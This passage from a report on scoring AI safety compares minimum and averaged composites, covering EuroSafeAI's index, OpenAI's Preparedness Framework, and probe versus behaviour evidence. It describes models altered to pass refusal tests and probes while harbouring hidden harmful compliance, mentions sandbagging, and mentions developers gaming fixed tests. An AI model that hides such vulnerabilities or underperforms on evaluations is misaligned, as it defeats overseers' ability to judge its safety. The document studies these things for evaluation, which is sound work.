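Adding tests does not make the minimum rule more likely to pass an unsafe system. A system that truly fails one axis can pass overall only if it passes the test for that axis. If that happens 5% of the time, the system passes overall at most 5% of the time, regardless of how many other tests there are or how their errors are related. The evaluator does not need to make the individual tests stricter to maintain this limit.

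Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. The evaluator starts from the hypothesis that the system falls short on at least one axis (a union of possibilities) and rejects it only if the system passes every test (an intersection). Berger (2016), in *Intersection-Union Tests*, recommends the method for hypotheses that are easy to express as a union.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the individual tests. Suppose the pass mark is 0.90 and the evaluator uses 400 prompts. If a measured score of 0.90 is enough to pass, a system that truly scores 0.89 passes about a quarter of the time. To keep the chance of passing below 5% for every system whose true score is 0.90 or lower, the evaluator must require 371 good replies out of 400, or nearly 0.93. A system then needs a true score of about 0.945 to pass 95% of the time.

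Drug regulators have long experience with this trade-off. Some clinical trials measure several outcomes, called co-primary endpoints, and the drug has to improve all of them. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives migraine as an example. One approach is to consider a drug effective only if it relieves both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. Trials of combination vaccines usually aim to show that the vaccine works against each pathogen.

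European guidance is similar. EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) cites Alzheimer's disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as conditions where a drug may need a significant result on every primary endpoint. Both regulators accept the usual significance level for each endpoint, because a company cannot pick its best result.

The FDA and EMEA also warn that requiring a trial to show an effect on every endpoint makes it more likely to miss a real benefit. In the FDA's example, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each of two independent endpoints has only a 64% chance of detecting both. Raising each chance to about 90% brings the chance of detecting both back to about 80%, but this takes more patients. EMEA notes that the chance of missing a real benefit can, at worst, equal the sum of the chances for the separate endpoints.

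Some people have proposed compensating for this by relaxing the significance level for each endpoint from 0.05 to 0.06 or 0.07. The FDA rejects the proposal because it would weaken the evidence on effects the agency considers critical. The same objection applies to an evaluator who lowers the pass mark on every axis so that fewer sound systems fail, because more unsound systems would pass too.

The FDA also advises careful thought before using more than two co-primary endpoints, and a safety composite may have ten axes. But adding prompts to a test is usually much cheaper than adding patients to a trial. In the example with a pass mark of 0.90, the system with a true score of 0.945 would pass all four tests 95% of the time if the evaluator used roughly 530 prompts per axis instead of 400. With ten axes, the evaluator would need roughly 620 per axis. The extra prompts are easy to add to automated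 tests but expensive for tests that need human experts.

The guarantee disappears if a developer can choose among results. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) contrasts the intersection-union test with the union-intersection test, where one significant result is enough, so each test has to be stricter. By the FDA's figures, if a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of succeeding on each independent endpoint, it has about a 5% chance of succeeding on at least one of two endpoints and a 22% chance with ten. Similarly, if a developer tests ten unsafe versions of a model and releases any that pass, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

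### Confidence intervals for a composite

A composite score should come with a confidence interval, and the right interval depends on how the errors in its component metrics are related. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) studies composites of three metrics for predictive models: accuracy, explainability and robustness. Because all three use the same test cases, an unusual sample can raise or lower several of them together.

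They estimate uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which draws new samples at random from the existing test cases, recomputes the score for each sample, and measures the spread of the results. A paired bootstrap uses each new sample for all three metrics, which preserves the relations between their errors. Drawing a separate sample for each metric treats the errors as independent.

Sokolov and colleagues compared the two in nine simulated scenarios where they knew the true score. A nominal 95% interval should contain the true score 95% of the time.

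| Method | Actual coverage across the nine scenarios |
|---|---|
| Paired bootstrap, composite score | 94.1% to 97.1% |
| Separate samples, composite score | 80.2% to 99.8% |
| Joint region for all three metrics | 92.7% to 95.2% |

Separate samples gave intervals that were too narrow when the errors were positively correlated and too wide when negatively correlated. For a mean of n sub-scores with equal standard errors, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent errors, where ρ is the average correlation. With four axes and a correlation of 0.3, the interval should be about 38% wider than one that assumes independence.

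Leaving out the correlation can change a verdict. In one example, Sokolov and colleagues multiplied the scores of two credit-risk models and got 0.827. The interval was 0.787 to 0.867 with the correlation included and 0.796 to 0.857 without it. If the pass mark is 0.79, the narrower interval lies entirely above it and gives a pass, but the correct interval includes the pass mark, so the result is undecided.

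The *delta method* estimates a composite's variance from the errors in its sub-scores and how fast the composite changes with each one. When one axis is clearly the lowest, the variance of the minimum depends, to a first approximation, only on that axis's error, and correlations with the other errors have no effect. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval for Model A's minimum is therefore the interval for its internal robustness, about 0.21 to 0.39.

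Standard confidence intervals for the minimum are unreliable near a tie, because a small error can change which axis is lowest. Sokolov and colleagues showed this with data on German borrowers, perturbing the inputs by increasing amounts until the robustness and accuracy scores crossed. At that point, the bootstrap interval for the minimum was 27% narrower than the delta-method interval for a logistic regression model and 23% narrower for a random forest. Neither interval is guaranteed to be valid at a tie, so the difference in width does not show which is more accurate. Sokolov and colleagues recommend looking at the intervals for the separate components or using methods designed for such cases.

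The separate intervals are enough for a pass/fail decision. To show that a system passes, the evaluator calculates a lower bound for each sub-score that is below the true value 95% of the time, and takes the smallest bound. This number is below the true minimum at least 95% of the time, because it can be no higher than the bound for the axis that is truly lowest. This holds even if axes tie or their errors are correlated. Showing that a system fails needs more care, because any axis could produce a false alarm. With four axes, allowing each upper bound a 1.25% chance of error keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

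With 100 prompts per axis, Model B's smallest lower bound is about 0.62, so the model passes at a mark of 0.60 even after allowing for error. At a mark of 0.65 the result is undecided. If the measured scores stayed the same, about 230 prompts per axis would be needed to show that Model B passes.

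## What a composite hides, and how safety decisions deal with it

A composite score loses information even when every sub-score is accurate and the scales match. If four sub-scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, 439 score profiles have a mean of 0.70, and 314 of them include at least one sub-score below 0.50. Only 175 profiles have a minimum of 0.70, and none of those includes a sub-score below 0.70. A low minimum leaves many more profiles possible. There are 1,695 with a minimum of 0.30, and the other three sub-scores can be anywhere from 0.30 to 1.

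### A zero behind a grade of C

EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) is a real example of a mean hiding a failed axis. EuroSafeAI, a research group in Zurich, scores models from 0 to 100 on four dimensions and averages the scores with equal weights. An average of 80 or more earns an A, 65 to 79 a B, 50 to 64 a C, and anything lower a D. The table shows six of the 14 models in the version that was online in April 2026. The last column is not EuroSafeAI's.

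| Model | Human rights | Resistance to sociopolitical harm | Resistance to historical revisionism | Anti-authoritarian alignment | Overall | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.3 | 99 | 97.2 | 80 | 88 (A) | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.2 | 100 | 79.1 | 79 | 84 (A) | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.3 | 97 | 95.1 | 56.7 | 79 (B) | 56.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6 | 89 | 92.2 | 63 | 78 (B) | 63 |
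| GLM-5 | 73 | 96 | 0 | 82 | 63 (C) | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 72.1 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 48 (D) | 0 |

EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026) for GLM-5 rates the model "Fair" overall, although the model scored 0 for keeping to documented facts about contested historical events. The certificate also prints all four sub-scores, with a D next to the zero, but a reader who sees only "C, 63 / 100" can't tell that one of them is zero.

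GLM-5's zero on historical revisionism may be wrong. Eight of the 14 models scored below 3 on that test, five scored above 79, and only one fell in between. GPT-5.2 got 79 and GPT-5-Codex, from the same company, got 2. Models might differ that much, but a fault in the test or its scoring seems at least as likely, and EuroSafeAI labels all its scores as preliminary. GLM-5's other three sub-scores average 84, an A. If the test was faulty, including the zero in the mean lowered GLM-5 by two grades, and a pass mark on the minimum would have failed eight models for no good reason.

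By June, EuroSafeAI had published a version with 17 models, without GLM-5. It gave only three sub-scores per model, omitting historical revisionism, although the text still described four dimensions. In that version, DeepSeek V3.2 has an overall score of 73 and a B. But EuroSafeAI's certificate for the same model lists its revisionism score as "undefined" and its overall score as "NaN" (not a number), and rates the model "Poor", with a D. The table averages the three available scores, whereas the certificate's calculation apparently includes the missing one.

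*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* addresses a similar problem, in which a system gives an answer without a confidence value. It treats the missing value as unavailable rather than zero, and calls for an explicit policy for handling it. For a composite that takes the minimum, the safest policy is to withhold the score until the missing result is available, because that axis could have the lowest score.

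### What the minimum leaves out

GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3 tie at 0 when scored by the minimum, even though GLM-5 is 36 points ahead on sociopolitical harm and 22 points ahead on anti-authoritarian alignment. MiMo V2 Flash and Phi-4 Mini also score 0. Mistral could raise Mistral Large 3 to GLM-5's level on both of those dimensions without changing the model's minimum.

The minimum also hides which axis failed. The invented Models A and C both score 0.30, but A is weak on internal robustness and C is weak on refusal. A developer might reasonably release A through a service that gives outsiders no access to the activations. That precaution would not address C's weakness.

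A minimum can hide large changes in the scores behind it. Between April and June, DeepSeek V3.2's minimum only fell from 56.7 to 55, but its anti-authoritarian alignment score rose from 57 to 68 and its human rights score fell from 68 to 55, so the lowest axis changed. The model has the same name in both versions, so EuroSafeAI probably changed the tests.

### What to report

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by publishing every sub-score with its confidence interval, naming the lowest axis, and saying how far it falls below the next-lowest. For the three invented models, with 100 tests per axis, the summary would look like this.

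| | Minimum | Lowest axis | 95% interval | Next-lowest axis | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | Internal robustness | 0.21 to 0.39 | Resistance to adversarial prompts (0.92) | 0.62 |
| Model B | 0.70 | Resistance to adversarial prompts | 0.61 to 0.79 | Internal robustness (0.71) | 0.01 |
| Model C | 0.30 | Refusal | 0.21 to 0.39 | Honesty (0.93) | 0.63 |

The margin is the most the minimum can rise if only one axis improves, and it helps show how certain we can be about which axis is lowest. B's margin is far smaller than the error in either score, so a report would need to say that either axis could be the lowest. EuroSafeAI's two versions are a reason to also include the date and version of each test and a list of missing results.

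Solozobov (2026) designs a metric along these lines in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*. It measures whether a test's records are complete enough to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim is about. If a test of an AI agent ends with "attack blocked", for example, the records should show what the agent tried to do, whether it had permission, and what the monitoring system observed. Solozobov defines eight properties of this kind. The score for each is the share of required pieces of evidence that the records contain and link to the decision. Reconstructing an action takes four pieces (the tool the agent called, the inputs, the result and the change it caused), so records with three of them score 0.75.

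The list of eight scores is the primary result. The headline number is the minimum over only the properties that the claim depends on, so a gap in irrelevant records cannot lower it. Solozobov also allows a weighted mean, but only alongside the full list, because the mean can be high even when a required property scores zero. One weakness is that inapplicable evidence still counts as missing. For example, when an agent only reads a file, its records lose a point for not showing a change, even though nothing changed.

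Solozobov's released software is simpler than this design. It makes twelve checks, scores each 1, 0.5 or 0, and averages the scores. Two public records, one from a coding agent and one from a web-research agent, both average 0.458. The coding record doesn't identify who or what scored the run, while the web-research record has gaps in its messages and tool calls. The software prints a list of gaps beside the average, and without that list a reader couldn't tell that the two records have different gaps.

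Taking the plain minimum of the twelve checks would be even worse. All three real records that Solozobov scored have at least two checks at 0, so they would tie at 0, although their averages range from 0.458 to 0.667. The software instead limits the verdict to "conditional" at best when certain key evidence is incomplete, however high the average. For example, an artificial record with an average of 0.833 gets only "conditional" because its notes on policy and on re-running the decision are incomplete.

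### Pass marks before a ranking

When an evaluator averages scores only for systems that pass on every axis, the result depends heavily on the pass marks. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds two safeguards. The evaluator sets the pass marks before seeing any results, and compares each one with the upper end of the plausible range for the error rate rather than with the observed rate. A system that makes no critical errors in 100 independent tests could still have a true error rate of nearly 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs 299 tests without an error.

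Four of the 14 models in EuroSafeAI's April scores pass if the pass mark is 60 on every dimension, with no allowance for error. Ranked by average, from highest to lowest, they are Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3 Coder Next, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Ranking by minimum would put GPT-5.2 ahead of Claude by 1.7 points. Since both models pass on every dimension, there is little reason to let such a small gap between their lowest scores outweigh Claude's 18-point lead on historical revisionism.

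The drawback is that a tiny difference in score near the pass mark can decide whether a system passes. DeepSeek V3.2 has a slightly higher average than Llama 4 Maverick, but fails because it scores 56.7 on anti-authoritarian alignment. If the pass mark were 55, it would pass and rank above Llama. Small changes to the pass marks can therefore matter more than large changes to the weights. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running more tests instead of failing a system when a score's uncertainty interval includes the pass mark.

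### Lowest-component rules in engineering

Engineers have long used similar rules. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels*, with 4 the most demanding. Shutting down a chemical plant safely might require a sensor, a controller and a valve to all work. For a chain like this, the standard's rules on hardware design limit the whole function to the level of its weakest element.

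The standard also limits the probability of failure, which the engineer has to add up across the parts. For systems that act only occasionally, level 3 allows a failure on 0.01% to 0.1% of demands, and level 2 on 0.1% to 1%. Three elements that each fail on 0.08% of demands are individually within level 3, but together they fail on about 0.24%, which is only level 2. The whole system's level can therefore be no higher than that of its lowest component, and may be lower.

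Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, also sets a minimum score in each area for each star rating. A car with excellent crash protection can lose stars because it does badly in another area. Euro NCAP publishes the area scores alongside the stars, so buyers can see why.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) applied a lowest-component rule to AI. It rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower in every category, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower in every category. OpenAI reasoned that abilities in different domains may improve at different speeds, so waiting for all of them to rise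 before applying limits would be less safe.

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) applies this rule. Before safeguards, GPT-4o was a borderline medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the other three categories. Its overall rating was medium because the highest of the four ratings set the overall one. Taking the highest risk is equivalent to taking the lowest safety score, and it loses the same information, since a model with medium risk in all four categories would have had the same overall rating. The loss did little harm here because OpenAI also published the separate ratings.

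OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead attaches requirements to each category. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High in any of the three needs tighter security. For biological and chemical capabilities, it also needs safeguards against misuse before external release. Cybersecurity requires those safeguards too, and is the only category that also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. Staff could not tell from an overall rating of High which of these safeguards a model needs.

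The 2025 framework also covers abilities that make the other ratings unreliable. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests, which OpenAI calls *sandbagging*, could appear below every threshold. OpenAI plans to either use a testing method that overcomes the underperformance or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. Neither a mean nor a minimum can correct for sandbagging, because both are calculated from the sub-scores without adjusting them.

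A rule that acts on the worst category protects only against the categories on its list. Persuasion, which set GPT-4o's overall rating, is no longer a tracked category. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company now handles it in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) objects that the framework gives low priority to evaluating 21 of the 24 risk categories in a repository compiled at MIT, and that OpenAI's chief executive can decide whether the evaluations happen at all. The count is less serious than it sounds, because the framework deliberately covers only the most severe harms, such as thousands of deaths. The objection about the chief executive is more serious, because risk thresholds are of little use if the evaluations are optional.

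If a model reaches a Critical threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August 2026 there was preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. By then the company was revising the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards.

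One category was enough to trigger a response, which is how the rule is meant to work. Changing the rules at that point may have been sensible, since the 2025 version did not specify the safeguards for Critical models. But the change shows a weakness of letting developers set their own pass marks, since they can move them when a model gets close.

### The worst reply to each question, then an average

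EuroSafeAI's newer project uses a minimum at one stage and an average at the next. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dashboard that covers four risks from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The dashboard is not an official EU tool and is not intended to certify models.

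The test has 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks. The software produces several new versions of each question. Some change the wording, the formality or the framing, one asks the model to reconsider its answer, and one places the request in an invented work scenario with documents and pressure to help. The original question doesn't count towards the score, in case the model saw it in training. In the worst-case view, a question's score is the model's lowest across its new versions, and the dashboard averages these scores over each category.

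Taking the minimum across versions makes sense because a person who is refused can reword the question. But the average across questions is compensatory, so a model that always helps with one kind of attack can offset this by refusing others.

| Model | Average view | Worst-case view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

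Scores for the 18 models fall by 15 to 37 points in the worst-case view. Gemma and Llama have the same average, but Llama's safety depends much more on how someone phrases the request. No model moves by more than two places in the ranking, though, so the choice between average and worst-case scores matters much more to an evaluator with a pass mark than to one who wants a ranking.

Worst-case scores drop partly because each extra version gives a model another chance to fail. They are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of versions.

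Some of the rewrites may also have changed the request. A person who compared 96 of them with the originals judged that 83% tested the same harm, but only 67% of those for harmful manipulation did. Manipulation is the lowest-scoring category for seven of nine developers in the dashboard's worst-case view, so if Emmerson and colleagues had also taken the minimum across categories, most developers' scores would have depended on the least reliable rewrites.

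Users can also count a model's lack of capability as a form of safety, in which case the dashboard takes a weighted geometric mean of the safety score and 100 minus a capability score. Counting it is reasonable because large-scale harm usually needs both the ability and the willingness to cause it. But if lacking either one is enough to prevent the harm, the composite should be the larger of the two numbers, not their mean. With equal weights, a model with a safety score of 20 and a capability score of 10 gets 42, although it may be too weak to do serious harm.

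Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and then rate how well they understood it. Twenty agreed that they knew what the score meant, but only ten agreed that they knew what it did not represent. This was a small convenience sample, and the ratings measure perceived rather than actual understanding. Still, the results suggest that publishing the full profile is not enough, and that evaluators should state the limits of the score next to it.

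### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

Compared with a weighted average, conjunctive scoring usually approves fewer unsafe systems and rejects more safe ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe systems are and how serious each kind of error is.

Suppose 20 of 100 systems fail one of four axes and the other 80 are sound. If each test has a 5% chance of error, conjunctive scoring wrongly approves about 1 of the 20 and, if the errors are independent, wrongly rejects about 15 of the 80. Suppose a weighted average wrongly approves 10 but wrongly rejects only about 2. Conjunctive scoring then prevents 9 wrong approvals but adds 13 wrong rejections, so it is the better rule if a wrong approval does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If only 2 of the 100 systems are unsafe, this threshold rises to about 18 times.

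For severe harms, even 18 seems low. A wrong rejection typically means some weeks of delay and further testing, while a developer who has published a dangerous model's weights cannot take them back. For an axis such as needless refusal, a wrong approval may do no more harm than a wrong rejection, and then the average is the better rule.

Weighted averages are also better for ranking models. If four sub-scores have equal and independent errors, the standard error of their mean is half that of any one of them. An evaluator would need four times as many tests on the lowest axis to measure it as precisely as the mean. The minimum also produces ties at the bottom of the scale, where a developer may most want to know whether a new version is an improvement. The four EuroSafeAI models at 0 are an example.

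### Where developers put their effort

Some axes take more work to improve than others, and a weighted score gives developers a reason to work on the easier ones. Suppose Model A's developer needs one week to raise refusal, resistance or honesty by 0.01, but three weeks to do the same for internal robustness. In 19 weeks, the developer can bring the first three axes to perfect scores. This raises the mean from 0.778 to 0.825 but leaves internal robustness at 0.30. A developer trying to raise the minimum would instead spend all 19 weeks on internal robustness, raising it to about 0.36.

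Using the minimum directs this effort towards the test on the lowest axis, and doing better on that test does not always improve the property the axis is supposed to measure. If an evaluator always changes the activations at the same layer, the developer can train the model to withstand changes there and leave the other layers as fragile as before. Raising A's internal robustness score to 0.90 this way would add 0.60 to the minimum but only 0.15 to the mean. Evaluators who use the minimum therefore have more reason to keep some tests secret and to vary them, especially on the lowest axis.

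A developer with influence over the list of axes can raise its score even more easily by getting a weak axis dropped. Without the historical revisionism axis, GLM-5's average in the April index would rise from 63 to 84 and its minimum from 0 to 73. Whether the index uses the average or the minimum, someone other than the developer needs to decide what the axes are and when one can be dropped.

A weighted score is easiest to justify when every system being compared is already acceptable, or when a developer is comparing versions of a model that is not yet being considered for release. In both cases, an improvement on any axis is worth having, and the evaluator can say how much improvement on one axis is worth a given improvement on another.

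Conjunctive scoring works best for release decisions where failure on any one axis could cause severe harm, the release is hard to undo, and the tests are accurate enough that most sound systems pass. It becomes harder to defend each time an evaluator adds an axis for completeness rather than because failing it would justify stopping the release.

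## What behaviour and internal representations each show

Before combining refusal rates and probe results into one composite score, an evaluator has to know what each is evidence for. This involves four separate claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves safely on the tests | Refusal rates, attack success rates, honesty under pressure | How the model behaves on other prompts |
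| A probe can read a property, such as harmfulness, from the model's activations | The probe's accuracy on new examples | Whether the property affects the model's answers |
| The model uses that property | Different answers after someone removes or alters the property in the activations | How large a change it takes to make the model unsafe |
| A small internal change would make the model unsafe | Harmful answers after a limited change to activations or weights, but not after a random change of the same size | Whether outsiders could make that change |

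None of these claims implies another. A probe may easily detect harmful requests in a model that answers them anyway. Another model may refuse every harmful request in the tests but rely on a single internal representation of harm to do so, in which case a small change to that representation switches off all its refusals.

### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, gives three reasons why an accurate probe can mislead. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the target property. The model's later layers may not use that property. A complex enough probe can also score well by fitting noise.

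Researchers can partly guard against a probe that memorises by also training it on words with random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. If the probe does about as well on the random labels as on the real ones, it has probably memorised the words. But a probe that passes this check may still detect information the model never uses. To test for this, researchers find the direction that the probe reads, remove it from the activations, and measure how much the model's performance changes.

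*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a more detailed test on Gemma 2 9B, with a probe that tells true statements from false ones. The researchers split the probe's direction into simpler features, using a separate network trained to break activations down. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe, and again by how strongly the model's behaviour responded to them. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.10. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe detected truth in the activations, but much of the information it used had little effect on the model's answers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly found that, in two smaller models, the features behind a probe's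 score mostly differed from those that drove the model's text.

A probe can also miss information that affects a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both this error and its opposite in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the parts of the image that showed the objects, but swapping in other activations there did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, a probe could recover little about the count, yet the same kind of swap changed the answer.

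### Models that pass both static tests

Refusal tests and probes are both static, meaning they observe a model without changing it. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* examines whether a model can pass both and still give harmful answers after one small internal change. The researchers trained an altered version of each of three small open models. The altered version was meant to refuse like the original in ordinary use but be easy to push into harmful answers with an internal change. They ran the same tests on both versions. Each cell below gives the original's result first.

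| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with plain harmful requests | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Compliance with jailbreak prompts | 7% / 0% | 0% / 33% | 20% / 27% |
| Probe's separation of refusals from harmful answers | 0.995 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.995 | 0.989 / 0.988 |
| Compliance after a targeted internal change | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Compliance after a random change of the same size | 1% / 0% | 5% / 1% | 12% / 7% |
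| Fine-tuning steps until 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 17 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

The altered versions did as well as the originals or slightly better on plain harmful requests, and answered harmless questions about as often. The jailbreak results differ more, but they come from only 15 prompts per model. Llama's altered version complied with five of them and the original with none, which could be chance (p = 0.06), while Gemma's original complied more often than its altered version.

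The researchers trained the probe on each original model's activations and then left it unchanged. The probe's separation is its average output on harmful answers minus its average output on refusals, so 1 is perfect. Separation stayed between 0.988 and 0.997 on all six models.

For the targeted test, an algorithm searched for a change of limited size at one middle layer that would make the model comply. The researchers didn't give the algorithm the direction they had used in training. The targeted changes worked far more often on the altered versions, while random changes of the same size had little effect on any model.

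Harmful fine-tuning gave the same result. The researchers measured compliance every five steps. All the altered versions had reached 80% compliance by the first measurement, while the originals took 10 to 25 steps. The altered versions also became compliant sooner on a separate set of harmful data, after about 13 steps against 20 for Gemma, 5 against 12 for Llama, and 5 against 18 for Qwen. This suggests that their speed was not due only to having seen similar data while being built.

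Another experiment tested whether the internal state causes the harmful answers. The researchers copied an altered version's activations at one layer into the original model while it processed a harmful request. The original Gemma then complied with 17% of requests, Llama with 55% and Qwen with 43%. When the researchers copied in the original's own activations instead, the compliance rates were 0%, 2% and 13%.

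The probe missed the weakness because it averaged activations over the words of the reply, where the altered versions looked like the originals. They differed at the last token of the request, before the reply began. On a scale where 0 is the original's average state at that point and 1 is the state of an openly harmful version, the altered versions were at 0.98 or 0.99 in the middle layers, even on requests they went on to refuse. By the last layer they had fallen to between 0.10 and 0.41.

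A better-placed probe might therefore have caught them. The paper mentions earlier work in which simple probes detected models with hidden harmful behaviour. But to draw the line from 0 to 1, the researchers needed an openly harmful version of the same model, which they made by fine-tuning. An evaluator who only observes a model doesn't have such a version.

A stronger behavioural test might have caught them too. The researchers also ran GCG, the attack that appends an optimised string to the request, but on only one of the three models, Llama. It succeeded on 13 of 25 requests with the altered version and 4 of 25 with the original. The paper concludes that behavioural testing cannot certify this kind of robustness. That seems right, but the Llama result suggests that a strong attack through the prompt can sometimes expose the weakness.

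The paper presents these models as proof that the failure can happen and makes no claim about how often it does. As a check, the researchers tested five released models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 60 harmful requests each.

| Released model | Complies with no change | Targeted change | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened against internal attacks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
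| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15% | 23% | 15% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (safety training removed) | 73% | 92% | 87% |

None of the four safety-trained models behaved like the altered versions. Qwen showed a modest weakness in a second test, which pushed its activations in one fixed direction. It complied with 16 of 60 requests, compared with 8 after a random push. Finding no model that behaved like the altered versions is mildly reassuring about ordinary training, but with only four models, the result would be compatible with a true rate of about 50% even if they were a random sample of released models. It also gives no reassurance about a developer who builds such a model on purpose.

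### What the minimum would have missed

The table below gives the results as sub-scores. Refusal is the share of plain harmful requests that the model did not comply with, and resistance is that share measured again after the targeted change.

| | Refusal | Probe | Minimum of these two | Resistance to internal change | Minimum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
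| Gemma, altered | 1.00 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Llama, original | 0.98 | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Llama, altered | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen, original | 0.87 | 0.989 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Qwen, altered | 0.95 | 0.988 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

If the score uses only refusal and the probe, two of the three altered versions score higher than their originals, and the altered versions meet any pass mark that the originals meet. Including the 15 jailbreak prompts would lower the score of Llama's altered version to 0.67, but all six models would still pass at a mark of 0.60.

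Taking the minimum ensures that a bad result on any axis lowers the composite score, but neither refusal nor the probe gave a bad result here. Only the intervention test lowered the score. Although refusal is behavioural evidence and the probe is representational, they can miss the same problems because both describe the unchanged model giving its usual answers. Adding more axes of this kind would make the composite look more thorough without making it more likely to detect these models.

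Qwen's original also fails the intervention test at the 0.60 threshold. It scores 0.52, close enough to the 0.46 of Gemma's altered version that the difference could be chance, so an evaluator couldn't use this test to tell a tampered model from one that was already fragile. That hardly matters to a developer about to publish a model's weights, because an attacker can exploit either. But the sub-score also depends on how large a change the evaluator allows, and a large enough change would probably break any of these models.

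The paper also proposes a *Latent Vulnerability Score*, which is roughly the drop in a reply's harmlessness rating divided by the logarithm of the size of the internal change. At the layer where the researchers had built in the weakness, the altered versions score 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals, though for Qwen the difference could be chance. An openly harmful model scores close to zero because its harmlessness rating has little room to fall. If an evaluator turned this into a sub-score where low vulnerability earns a 1, the openly harmful model would get nearly 1. Taking the minimum would still give that model a low composite score, because it would fail on refusal. In a mean, its high "robustness" sub-score would partly offset its harmful answers, as it does for Model C.

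### Scoring safety from activations alone

Some researchers have tried to compute a safety score entirely from activations. This could take much less effort than *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find failures. They usually test such a score by comparing it with the model's behaviour. A score that matches behaviour is an easier substitute for red-teaming but adds little new evidence. If the two disagree, someone needs a third kind of test to find out which is right.

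Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, propose the *Alignment Quality Index* (AQI), which measures how far apart safe and unsafe examples lie in a model's activations. It combines two standard measures of how well points form groups:

AQI = λ × (1 / XBI) + (1 − λ) × CHI

XBI, the Xie–Beni index, divides the average squared distance between the examples and their group's centre by the squared distance between the two centres. CHI, the Calinski–Harabasz index, compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. Borah and colleagues say XBI captures local compactness and CHI captures global separation. By default, λ is 0.5.

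However, both indices measure the same thing when the two groups are equal in size. For n examples in total, CHI equals ((n − 2) / 4) × (1 / XBI). With 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples, CHI is about 250 times as large as 1 / XBI, so the combined score is almost entirely CHI. The raw score also grows with the number of examples, so it needs rescaling before results can be compared.

Borah and colleagues checked AQI against two behavioural scores, G-Eval (in which GPT-4 marks replies against a rubric) and ratings from another AI judge. They used four set-ups based on Llama 2 7B.

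| Set-up | AQI | G-Eval | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
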